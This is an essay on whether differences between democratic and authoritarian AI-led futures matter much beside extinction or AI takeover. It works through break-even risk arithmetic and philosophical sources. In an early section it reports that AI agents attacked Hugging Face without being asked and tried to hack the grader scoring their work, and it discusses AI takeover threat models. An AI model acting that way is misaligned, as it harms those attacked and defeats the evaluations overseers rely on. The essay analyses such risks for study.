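# Whether Differences Between Human-Led Futures Are Small Compared With Human Extinction

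## What is being compared, and how much risk the difference is worth

Several companies are trying to build AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. AI far beyond human ability is usually called superintelligence. One worry is that an authoritarian state, usually assumed to be China, might build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. Another is that nobody might control the systems, and humanity could lose its say over the future or die out. People disagree about how these outcomes compare. Some think the difference between a future led by a democracy and one led by an authoritarian state is tiny compared with the loss from extinction, so hardly any extra risk of extinction is worth accepting to get the better government. Others answer that a permanent dictatorship, mass suffering or a wasted future could be as bad as extinction, or worse.

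The comparison involves four outcomes:

- A democracy-led future. People keep control of advanced AI, and a democracy or an alliance of democracies has the largest say in what happens next.
- An authoritarian-led future. People keep control, but the largest say belongs to a state whose rulers answer to no voters.
- AI takeover that spares humans. AI systems gain lasting control against people's will, and people live on without deciding anything that matters.
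- Extinction.

The first two are human-led futures, in which some people, however few, still decide how things go. This category includes both a world ruled forever by one dictator and a world of free republics.

Takeover is a real worry because AI systems can be misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from those their makers intended. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the alignment researcher, Patel describes alignment as getting a superintelligence to do what people ask in the way they mean it. There are already small examples of misalignment. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out that nobody had asked for the attack, and that the agents also tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. He thinks a swarm with similar aims and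 greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

In moral philosophy, an existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. By that definition, an AI takeover would normally count even if everyone survived it, and a permanent dictatorship might count too if it was bad enough. The definition causes much confusion, because two people can agree that preventing existential catastrophe comes first and still disagree about whether a Chinese victory would be one. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most of all, in today's largest decisions. A longtermist judges each outcome by everything that follows from it, perhaps over millions of years, and the fate of the people now alive is a small part of that total.

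### The two camps

Amodei writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but he also wants AI development to slow down. In the September essay he calls building the technology too fast reckless. He also writes that not building it deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. He therefore argues that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead the projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes this passage in *The Race to What?*.

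Amodei (2026) repeated the point on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, but calls a pause or a stop infeasible and undesirable: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same sentence, he says he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He is willing to accept some risk for the sake of who leads, but he does not say how much.

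Politicians tend to leave the condition out. Asked in September about slowing down, President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins", a remark quoted with dismay in the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

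Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that nobody would win a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, calls ASI "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp." They argue that nobody yet knows how to put any particular goal into such a system, so the builder's politics make no difference to what it does. They advise world leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and they consider it a trap to ask now what to do with a safe superintelligence, because the question makes ASI look like a prize. Soares told an interviewer in October that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology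 Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). The idea has some support in the US Congress, where Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar promoted the bill in reply to Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

### A scale and a break-even

The two camps disagree about several things at once, and a little arithmetic separates them. Give catastrophe, meaning extinction or AI takeover, the value 0. Give the future in which one's own side leads the value 1. Call the value of the future in which the rival leads R. If R is 0.95, the rival's future is worth 95 per cent of one's own; if R is 0.1, nine tenths of the value is lost; if R is below zero, the rival's future is worse than the catastrophe. Write p for the chance of catastrophe, and w for the chance that one's own side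 leads if no catastrophe happens. The expected value is then

(1 − p) × [w + (1 − w) × R]

The square bracket is the average worth of a future that escapes catastrophe. The factor in front is the chance of getting one.

As an invented example, suppose that p is 10 per cent with careful development and that each side has an even chance of leading. Racing, which here means going faster at some cost in safety, can raise w for one's own side from 50 to 80 per cent, but it also raises p. The break-even risk is the largest rise in p that does not lower the expected value.

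If R = 0.95, the bracket without racing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, and the expected value is 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775. With racing, the bracket is 0.99. The chance of escaping catastrophe must then be at least 0.8775 / 0.99, or 88.6 per cent, so p can be at most 11.4 per cent and the break-even risk is about 1.4 percentage points. If R = 0.1, racing raises the bracket from 0.55 to 0.82, p can be at most 39.6 per cent, and the break-even risk is about 30 points. If R = −0.5, the break-even risk is about 58 points.

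The general expression, with w₁ for the chance of leading without racing and w₂ for the chance with it, is

break-even risk = (1 − p) × (w₂ − w₁) × (1 − R) / [w₂ + (1 − w₂) × R]

The table gives the break-even risk in percentage points for a wider range of R. The second column uses the numbers above. The third starts from p = 50 per cent, roughly where Soares would put it. Racing gains less in the last column, because one's own side would lead 70 per cent of the time without it.

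| R | p = 10%, w from 50% to 80% | p = 50%, w from 50% to 80% | p = 10%, w from 70% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| 0 | 34 | 19 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 58 | 32 | 19 |

Moving across a row changes the answer by a factor of about two or three, while moving down the first column of results changes it more than two hundredfold. So for people who think racing is possible, helps their own side and adds a moderate amount of danger, the dispute is about R. Someone who believes that extinction would forfeit an astronomically large future, and that either government would secure nearly all of it, puts R close to 1 and should refuse to add even one point of risk in most of these cases. Someone who expects a permanent dictatorship to waste most of that future puts R near 0 and could accept a very dangerous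 race. Negative values of R quickly produce extreme results. At R = −1, with even odds of leading, the good and bad futures cancel out, so the starting position is worth exactly 0 and any gamble that raises w breaks even only when catastrophe is certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a view on R. If a halt would keep p at 10 per cent and a race would push it to 95, the race adds 85 points, which is more than any entry in the table, so they can treat the question of whose values win as premature. Evidence about how bad Chinese rule would be, however strong, should therefore not change their position much, but evidence that alignment is easier than they think would.

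### Where the other inputs are shaky

No one has measured p. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). In Patel's interview, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowing down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate concerns what AI could do, and does not include the chance that it would try and succeed. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build AI. The objection is right, and the formula can accommodate it because it compares p under two ways of building AI.

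Still, his argument exposes a simplification in the formula, which uses the same p whoever leads. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. One is domination, and the other is that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Suppose the rival's project carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and one's own carried 10 per cent. Moving 30 points of the probability of leading from the rival to oneself would then cut the chance of catastrophe by about 3 points, more than twice what the difference in values is worth at R = 0.95. Someone who thinks the two governments would lead to almost equally good futures could still want America ahead, purely on grounds of safety. The weak point is the 10 per cent, because a race reduces the care that is supposed to justify it.

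It is also unclear how much racing raises w. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow closely on American work. If American companies held finished models back for longer, Chinese companies would therefore have less to learn from, and the true gap might even widen. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink America's lead, but probably not eliminate it. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If these estimates are about right, the last column of the table is closer to the truth than the first, and slowing down gives up little. Christiano, in Patel's account, has another worry about racing: China could steal a superintelligence that American labs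 had failed to secure, in which case the faster side would have added to the danger and still lost its lead.

The same calculation applies to the Chinese government, with a Chinese-led future valued at 1. If both governments reason this way and race, w returns to 50 per cent but the extra danger remains. At R = 0.1, with p now at 40 per cent, the expected value falls from 0.495 to 0.33, even though racing looked worthwhile to each side. A race may also add danger from outside the AI systems. Bauschard cites a warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed an American breakthrough was close. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and that four days earlier the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had carried a warning that AI could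 threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slowing down.

R depends on what "leading" means. Bauschard fairly complains that the word can refer to test scores, drones, factories or many other things, and that what counts is a durable difference in what one side can do to the other. A Chinese lead might mean that China rules other countries, that other countries copy it, or only that the Communist Party becomes impossible to remove at home. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes an objection that applies to the last case, that a country's authoritarian rule over its own people does not show that it threatens anyone else. If one fifth of the future falls under a regime worth 0.1 and the rest goes as well as it would have anyway, R is 0.82 and the break-even risk drops from 30 points to 5. A low R therefore requires both that the regime's future would be bad and that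 it would be nearly everyone's future.

One's own side could win and still produce a bad future, even though the calculation values that future at 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's warning that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Allowing for a bad outcome after victory lowers the break-even risk only modestly. If a victorious America had an even chance of turning into a regime worth 0.1, the ratio between the two sides' futures would rise from 0.1 to 0.18, and the break-even risk would fall from 30 points to 26. The race would still be worth nearly as much extra risk, though the gain from winning would be much smaller.

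The 0 is also an assumption, and it matters more than the 1. It gives extinction the same value as a takeover that leaves people alive, and assumes that whatever AI systems did with the world afterwards would have no value, good or bad. At R = 0.1, setting the average catastrophe at 0.2, because the systems might go on to build something worthwhile, raises the break-even risk from 30 points to 39. Setting it at −0.5, out of fear for the survivors, lowers the break-even risk to 18.

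## The argument that extinction outweighs every difference between governments

People who put R close to 1 usually get there by thinking about how large the future could be. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value there could ever be lies in the far future.
2. Extinction or AI takeover would forfeit nearly all of it.
3. Any human-led future would keep most of it.
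4. Therefore the differences between human-led futures are small beside the loss from extinction or AI takeover.

On the scale from the previous section, premise 2 puts catastrophe at about 0 and premise 3 puts R near 1. The word "most" in premise 3 is too weak, because the conclusion follows only if any human-led future would keep nearly all of the value. If some kept only 60 per cent, two human-led futures could differ by 40 per cent of the value at stake. With R at 0.6, the break-even risk is about 12 percentage points in the earlier example, where racing raises the chance of leading from 50 to 80 per cent.

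### Where the premises come from

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) ended his book *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the bigger gap between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit believed that the gap between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so if the whole possible history lasted a day, everything up to now would have taken a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion works out at about 0.4 seconds.)

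Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count all the happiness that later people would have had. Others care less about the total than about the highest achievements in science, art and progress towards a just world community, most of which would still lie ahead. People who care about that last kind of progress have reason to doubt premise 3, because a permanent dictatorship could prevent it almost as surely as extinction. Parfit's comparison also doesn't consider differences between governments. The survivors of his 99 per cent war matter so much because they could rebuild and continue human history. Premise 3 applies the same reasoning to people under a permanent dictatorship, who might never get that chance.

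Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, applied similar reasoning to the Cold War question of whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. He noticed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than the Soviets, while supporters tended to fear the Soviets more. He argued, roughly, that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans and their allies, for everyone else alive, and for future generations, so preventing it was considerably more important. In his view, American nuclear deterrence carried a significant chance of war, perhaps within 30 years. Relying on conventional defence would lower that chance without raising the chance of Soviet domination by a significantly larger amount. He concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons, although some third policy might be better still.

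The argument depends heavily on the claim about future generations. McMahan held that ensuring they exist matters considerably more than ensuring they do not live under Soviet rule. He assumed that most lives under Soviet rule would be worth living, and added that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". That expectation was reasonable for the Soviet Union but is much less safe for a government with advanced AI to keep it in power.

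The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a different rule for people who can rank disasters but cannot put reliable numbers on them. He advised them to choose whatever gives the best chance of avoiding every disaster, and he thought nuclear deterrence did. Applied to AI, his rule would mean trying to avoid both a rival's victory and an AI takeover, regardless of how much worse one is than the other, so the size of the future would not matter. McMahan replied that, without numbers, nobody can be sure which policy has the better chance of avoiding both. The reply seems right, so people still have to guess at R.

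Nick Bostrom put figures on premise 1 in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If computers could run minds like ours, the estimate rises to about 10³⁸ lives in every century. On these figures, even a short delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

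In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned this argument into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, quotes the rule and argues against it.

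Maxipok applies to some political outcomes as well as to extinction, since Forethought's examples of existential catastrophe include a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes. Someone who follows Maxipok and expects China to set up such a regime could therefore support a race if it reduced that risk by more than it increased the risk of AI takeover. Only people who already accept premise 3 can use Maxipok to argue against racing to determine who governs.

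### Whether foreign values would be worse

A cosmopolitan has no reason to prefer an American future just because Americans would enjoy it. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) presents the cosmopolitan form of the argument as a dialogue based on conversations with her friends about racing to build powerful AI.

Grace says that nobody has an incentive to race if the prize is mutual death. Her friends answer that there may be a small chance of surviving, that in that case it might be a bit better for their own side to take control, and that the other side will build the AI anyway. She suggests working on safety, which would help everyone end up with a safe AI. They doubt that the other side would use the research, and add that the other side's values are probably worse. Grace then asks, "If they succeed at alignment, are foreign values really worse than local ones?" She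 suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating something like a utopia.

The friends accept for the sake of argument that being human might lead everyone to similar values in the end. They worry that the other side might be more foolish and lock in whatever it wants at the moment, without thinking it through. Even if every project were that foolish, their own side might lock in better values, however poorly thought through, and would be more likely to use safety ideas. On this argument, racing could be right even if it would probably kill everyone, and even if any survivors would probably squander most of the value.

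Writing the argument down helps, because the friends are making claims about different quantities. How likely the other side is to use safety ideas affects p, the chance of catastrophe. Early lock-in and worse values affect R. Their remark about squandering is compatible with a low R. If one's own side would realise only 2 per cent of the value of the best possible future and the rival 1 per cent, both would waste nearly all of that value, but one future would be worth twice as much as the other, and R would be 0.5.

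Equal concern for everyone does not close that gap, because a cosmopolitan who cares as much about a Chinese citizen's life as an American's has to ask how both would fare under each government. A government's record of letting its rulers act without correction might be a reason to expect its values to do worse, though its being foreign is not. Grace's question does shift the burden of proof. Someone who says that a rival's future would be much worse has to explain why the difference would survive a great deal of time and intelligence, and her friends' explanation is lock-in.

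### What the size of the future leaves unchanged

"The whole future is on the line!" is the friends' reason for racing. It is also Bostrom's reason for caution. The same fact can support both because it enlarges every outcome alike. Suppose that the best possible future contains V units of value, that one's own side would achieve a share a of them, and that the rival would achieve a share b. Then

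R = (b × V) / (a × V) = b / a

and V has gone. Moving from a future of a billion lives to one of 10³⁸ makes extinction worse by a factor of 10²⁹, and it makes a rival's waste worse by exactly the same factor. If a rival would waste a tenth of 10³⁸ possible lives, the loss is 10³⁷ lives, which is far more than anything at stake in ordinary politics and still a tenth of the loss from extinction. Premise 1 therefore makes both risks look enormous, and gives no help in comparing them.

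The size of the future strengthens the argument when a bad government does a fixed amount of damage. If a regime wasted everything for a thousand years and then fell, and humanity did as well as it would have done anyway for the rest of a billion years, the loss would be one millionth of the total. R would be 0.999999, and with the numbers from the earlier example the break-even risk would be about one chance in four million. The longer the future, the smaller the share lost. But if a regime never fell and wasted a tenth of whatever there was, R would be 0.9 however long the future lasted, and the break-even risk would be about 2.8 percentage points. The argument from scale therefore works only for differences that fade. McMahan's comparison would have been much closer without his remark about Soviet rule.

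One could defend premise 3 by appealing to what Forethought calls persistence skepticism. On this view, the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships eventually fade, and only the end of civilization makes a lasting difference. But an AI takeover would not end the civilization that humans started, even if every human died, because the AI systems would carry it on. A consistent skeptic should therefore put little weight on AI alignment, and premise 2 would hold for extinction events that leave nobody and nothing to carry on civilization, but not for AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

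### Dichotomy

For differences that last, premise 3 needs support other than size. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call the underlying assumption Dichotomy in *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of their paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forethought defines it in terms of the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds that a large share of the probability falls on futures worth about zero, another large share falls on futures of some very high value, and little falls in between. It also holds that nothing people do now could move the future outside these two clusters. Maxipok follows if, in addition, people can change the total chance of landing in the low cluster and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the distance between clusters.

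Bostrom had seen that his approach depended on something like this. In a 2013 reply that Forethought quotes, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are. He also mentioned a reason to expect the sharp division, which is that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best path over time, as if drawn into a basin of attraction. This position is much more cautious than the one people often take from the slogan.

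Premises 2 and 3 together come close to implying Dichotomy, since they put catastrophe near the bottom and every human-led future near the top. But Dichotomy does not imply both premises, because it leaves open which cluster an authoritarian-led future would land in. If a democracy-led future had an 80 per cent chance of reaching the high cluster and an authoritarian-led future had a 40 per cent chance, Dichotomy would be true and R would be 0.5. One defence of Dichotomy that Forethought considers even makes premise 3 less likely. It holds that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost every other likely use. If so, futures do divide sharply, but a human-led future that missed the best use would be nearly worthless, and it would matter a great deal which government was more likely to find it. A different defence relies on upper limits on value, which raise separate questions.

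MacAskill and Assadi have two general objections to Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If a group that uses resources excellently controls 30 per cent of the total and the rest go to waste, the future is worth 30 per cent of the best possible one, and the share could be any other percentage. This objection fits the rivalry between America and China, because two large powers might split space roughly in proportion to their strength at the time. Shifting the split by a few points would then change the value of the future by a few points without preventing any catastrophe. The objection is weaker if there are thousands of independent groups. Good and bad territories would average out, so total value would vary little between possible futures, and surviving until the division would again matter most.

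The other objection is that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over the possibilities, and the average of a two-peaked distribution and a spread-out one has plenty of probability in the middle. Suppose one gives even odds to a view on which the rival's future is as good as one's own and a view on which it is worth 0.8. The average R is 0.9 if the stakes are equal on both views. If the best futures were worth a thousand times more on the first view, that view would dominate the average and R would be about 0.9998. MacAskill and Assadi are wary of weighing views in this way. Applied to the idea that the best uses are vastly better, it gives more influence to whichever view has the largest stakes, and there is always a more extreme view that is not proportionately less likely, so the expected value is undefined. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the method, but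 it doesn't settle what the right weights are.

### Survival and trajectory

Forethought splits the benefit of any action into a part that comes from making catastrophe less likely and a part that comes from making the surviving future better. Write P₀ for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and P₁ for the chance with it. Write K₀ and K₁ for the average value of the future, in each case, given that no catastrophe happens. Then

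gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first product is the survival part, which Forethought calls existential impact, and the second is the trajectory part. Both products use the two factors from the previous section's formula, where P is 1 − p and K is the square bracket. A race changes both factors. Suppose it raises the chance of leading from 50 to 80 per cent, as before, and raises p from 10 to 15 per cent. The table gives the result for two values of R, along with a case that MacAskill and Assadi invented to show how Maxipok can go wrong.

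| Case | Survival part | Trajectory part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, R = 0.95 | −0.049 | +0.013 | −0.036 |
| Race, R = 0.1 | −0.028 | +0.230 | +0.202 |
| Strong World Government | +0.010 | −0.050 | −0.040 |

In the Strong World Government case, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5 per cent at all future times. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. That is the worse choice, because the expected value of the future is 0.95 with the world government and 0.99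 without it.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and if it were half a per cent, Maxipok would have given the right answer. The same arithmetic can also favour worse government. If a treaty that gave authoritarian states more influence reduced the future's value by 5 per cent but cut the chance of AI takeover from 10 to 2 per cent, expected value would rise from 0.9 to about 0.93. The original case does show that a modest permanent loss can outweigh a small risk of extinction, so anyone who wants to dismiss differences between governments has to argue that they are small or temporary.

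Defenders of Maxipok can fairly object that a single counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which is useful if it gives good advice more often than the alternatives would. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stronger claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. One could reject that claim and still find Maxipok a good guide. There is also a practical case for Maxipok. Rival governments such as the United States and China might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it far harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. A government that gives up the simple aim of avoiding catastrophe may end up trying to impose its own preferred future.

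Another reply replaces Dichotomy with a weaker claim. Most lock-ins that would predictably matter in the long run, and would take humanity off the best path, might leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so Maxipok would already cover them. This is probably the best defence of Maxipok, but it contradicts premise 3. If a permanent authoritarian regime is such a lock-in, R is below 0.1 and, in the earlier example, a race could be worth 30 points of added risk. Anyone who wants to keep both Maxipok and the claim that human-led futures hardly differ has to explain why dictatorship would be an exception.

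### Putting safety first against a worse rival

Someone who rejects premise 3 can still have reasons to hold back. Grace describes a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and building brings a 50 per cent chance of doom, in which everyone loses ten. If the world survives and only one player has built, the builder takes ten units from the other, so the game treats conquest by a rival as exactly as bad as extinction. Still, each player does best by copying the other. If the other holds back, the expected payoff is −1 for building and 0 for holding back; if the other builds, it is −6 for building and −10 for holding back. Mutual restraint is stable if each side can trust the other. Grace (2026) later made the general point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishing between people racing and people being in a situation where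 racing is the best selfish strategy.

In Grace's fuller model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and whoever puts more into capabilities is more likely to build artificial general intelligence first. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. In her example, AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre, worth 5 per cent of utopia or minus 5 per cent. The opponent puts all its effort into capabilities and would also be a somewhat worse winner. Even if it succeeds at alignment, it has a 5 per cent chance of ending up with a mediocre bad outcome, while one's own side reliably gets the best. It also has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a terrible lock-in where one's own side would choose a good one. Putting all of one's own effort into safety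 would cut one's chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero, but half of that safety work would carry over to the opponent.

In Grace's model, this player should put everything into safety, because a rival's victory with half of full safety is better than the player's own victory with none. Most people would probably expect the player to race, but a rough reconstruction supports Grace's result. If half of full safety halves both dangers, putting safety first has an expected value of about 0.88, where utopia is 1, and racing has an expected value of about 0.84.

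The result is less sensitive to how much of the safety work the opponent uses than to how good the opponent's future would be. With everything else unchanged, safety first comes out ahead as long as the opponent benefits from at least about 18 per cent of the safety work, rather than the assumed half, which partly answers the friends' worry that the other side might ignore the research. But Grace assumes that if the opponent gets alignment right, its future is worth about 95 per cent of one's own, and racing would win if that figure fell below about 86 per cent. If the small value of mediocre outcomes is ignored and half of the safety work still carries over, safety first beats racing whenever R, the relative value of the opponent's future, is greater than 1 minus the total danger of building AI without safety work. At a danger of 14 per cent, R has to be above 0.86, and at a danger of 50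 per cent, it has to be above 0.5.

Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious whether to go faster or slower.

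## Whether most surviving futures come close to the best one

Grace's advice to put safety first depends on the rival's future being worth nearly as much as one's own. One defense of that assumption is that almost every future that avoids catastrophe comes close to the best one. Give the best future the value 1, and suppose that a democracy and an authoritarian state are equally likely to lead. If surviving futures are worth 0.95 on average, the authoritarian future is worth at least 0.9, even if the democratic one is perfect. R could then not fall below 0.9, which would settle the dispute about governments. If the average is 0.1, R could be almost anything. Both futures might be worth 0.1, which makes R equal to 1, or the democratic one might be worth 0.2 and the authoritarian one nothing, which makes R equal to 0.

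### Linear and bounded value

The average depends partly on how value adds up. On a linear view, twice as much good is always twice as valuable. On a bounded view, total value approaches a ceiling, and beyond some point extra good hardly counts. A simple bounded formula is

value = 1 − e^(−W/k)

where W is the total amount of good, measured in good lives, and k sets how soon the ceiling takes effect. When W equals k, value has reached 63 per cent of the ceiling.

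Suppose k is 10¹² good lives and one's own side would produce 10¹⁴ of them. A rival would produce as many lives, each half as good, so its W is 5 × 10¹³. The two futures are then worth 1 − e^(−100) and 1 − e^(−50), which differ by about 2 × 10⁻²². On a linear view, the rival's future is worth half as much. The table shows how the same two futures compare as the ceiling rises. The last column gives the break-even risk, in percentage points, for the earlier race example.

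| k (good lives) | Own future | Rival's future | R | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹² | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | almost 0 |
| 10¹³ | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.2 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 11 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.00995 | 0.00499 | 0.50 | 15 |
| no ceiling (linear) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 15 |

So a ceiling makes the two governments nearly equal only if it is low compared with what either would achieve. But as Forethought points out, if the ceiling is so low that the world is already near it, extinction would destroy little future value. With k at 10⁹, the eight billion people alive now would score 0.9997 if each had a good life, and everyone who came after them could add only 0.0003. The argument that extinction matters far more than political differences therefore works only if the ceiling is well above the value of today's world and well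 below what either government would achieve, and it isn't obvious why the correct moral view would put it there.

There is still a good reason to want a ceiling on value. Forethought uses *common-sense utopia* to mean a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call that a success. But it uses roughly one star out of the 10²² or so that humanity could reach, so on a linear view it achieves at most about one part in 10²² of the possible value. That view implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is at least 10¹⁷ times as good as common-sense utopia for certain, which hardly anyone believes.

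Ceilings also help with gambles that have no well-defined average. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses a related remedy but ultimately does not endorse it. The remedy is to replace expected value with a risk-sensitive theory, for example through a non-linear utility function.

### Why a wonderful future might still fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future could satisfy nearly everyone living in it and still miss most of the value it could have had. Their "best feasible future" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give this future a value of 1 and extinction with no worthwhile successor a value of 0, and use gambles to define the values in between. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. A eutopia achieves at least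 90 per cent of the best feasible future's value, and a "mostly-great" future at least half.

This definition makes their conclusion demanding. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, one should hope for a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious. (They add that hoping for a gamble is different from being entitled to take it on other people's behalf.)

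They begin with history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today's world also looks bad from almost any moral position. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery on farms every year. Someone who thinks abortion is killing counts more than 70 million deaths a year. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere sees millions of children dying of easily prevented diseases. These positions contradict one another, but each implies that the world has lost much of its potential value through a flaw that many decent people don't notice or don't mind.

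Greater wealth would probably save the dying children, so Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what could still go wrong in a world as rich and free as common-sense utopia, even if nobody living there felt that anything was missing. Its people might stay near one star when they could have filled galaxies with happy lives. They might own conscious digital minds as people now own software, or give those minds the vote and find that human values no longer have any influence. They might fill space with machines in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or with lives of knowledge and friendship when only experience matters. They might let whoever arrives first claim the stars.

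Only some of these mistakes seem more likely under a dictatorship than under a democracy. Rulers who answer to no voters could more easily seize the stars for themselves or lock in their own unexamined values. But voters have no obvious advantage over dictators in judging how many people there should be or what makes a digital mind's life go well. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, the idea that a larger society is better, other things equal, isn't intuitive to people today, and an elected government would probably reflect that.

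### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product, rather than the sum, of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and scale. If five factors are each at 0.7, their product is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives another example, in which ten factors at 0.9 have a product of about 0.35.

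One toy model scores a future by multiplying several factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each extra factor halves the average score. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. Only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48, and the average is about 6.5 per cent of that.

The result depends almost entirely on multiplying the factors and letting them fall close to zero. If each factor ranged between 0.5 and 1, the average product of five would be 0.24, about eight times higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplication by comparing a future to a person's life. Someone with good health, friends and money who also has severe depression may be closer to the median person than to the happiest. That seems true, but such a life is rarely worth nothing, which suggests that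 a typical flaw removes only part of the value. Nobody knows how large that part would be for a civilization.

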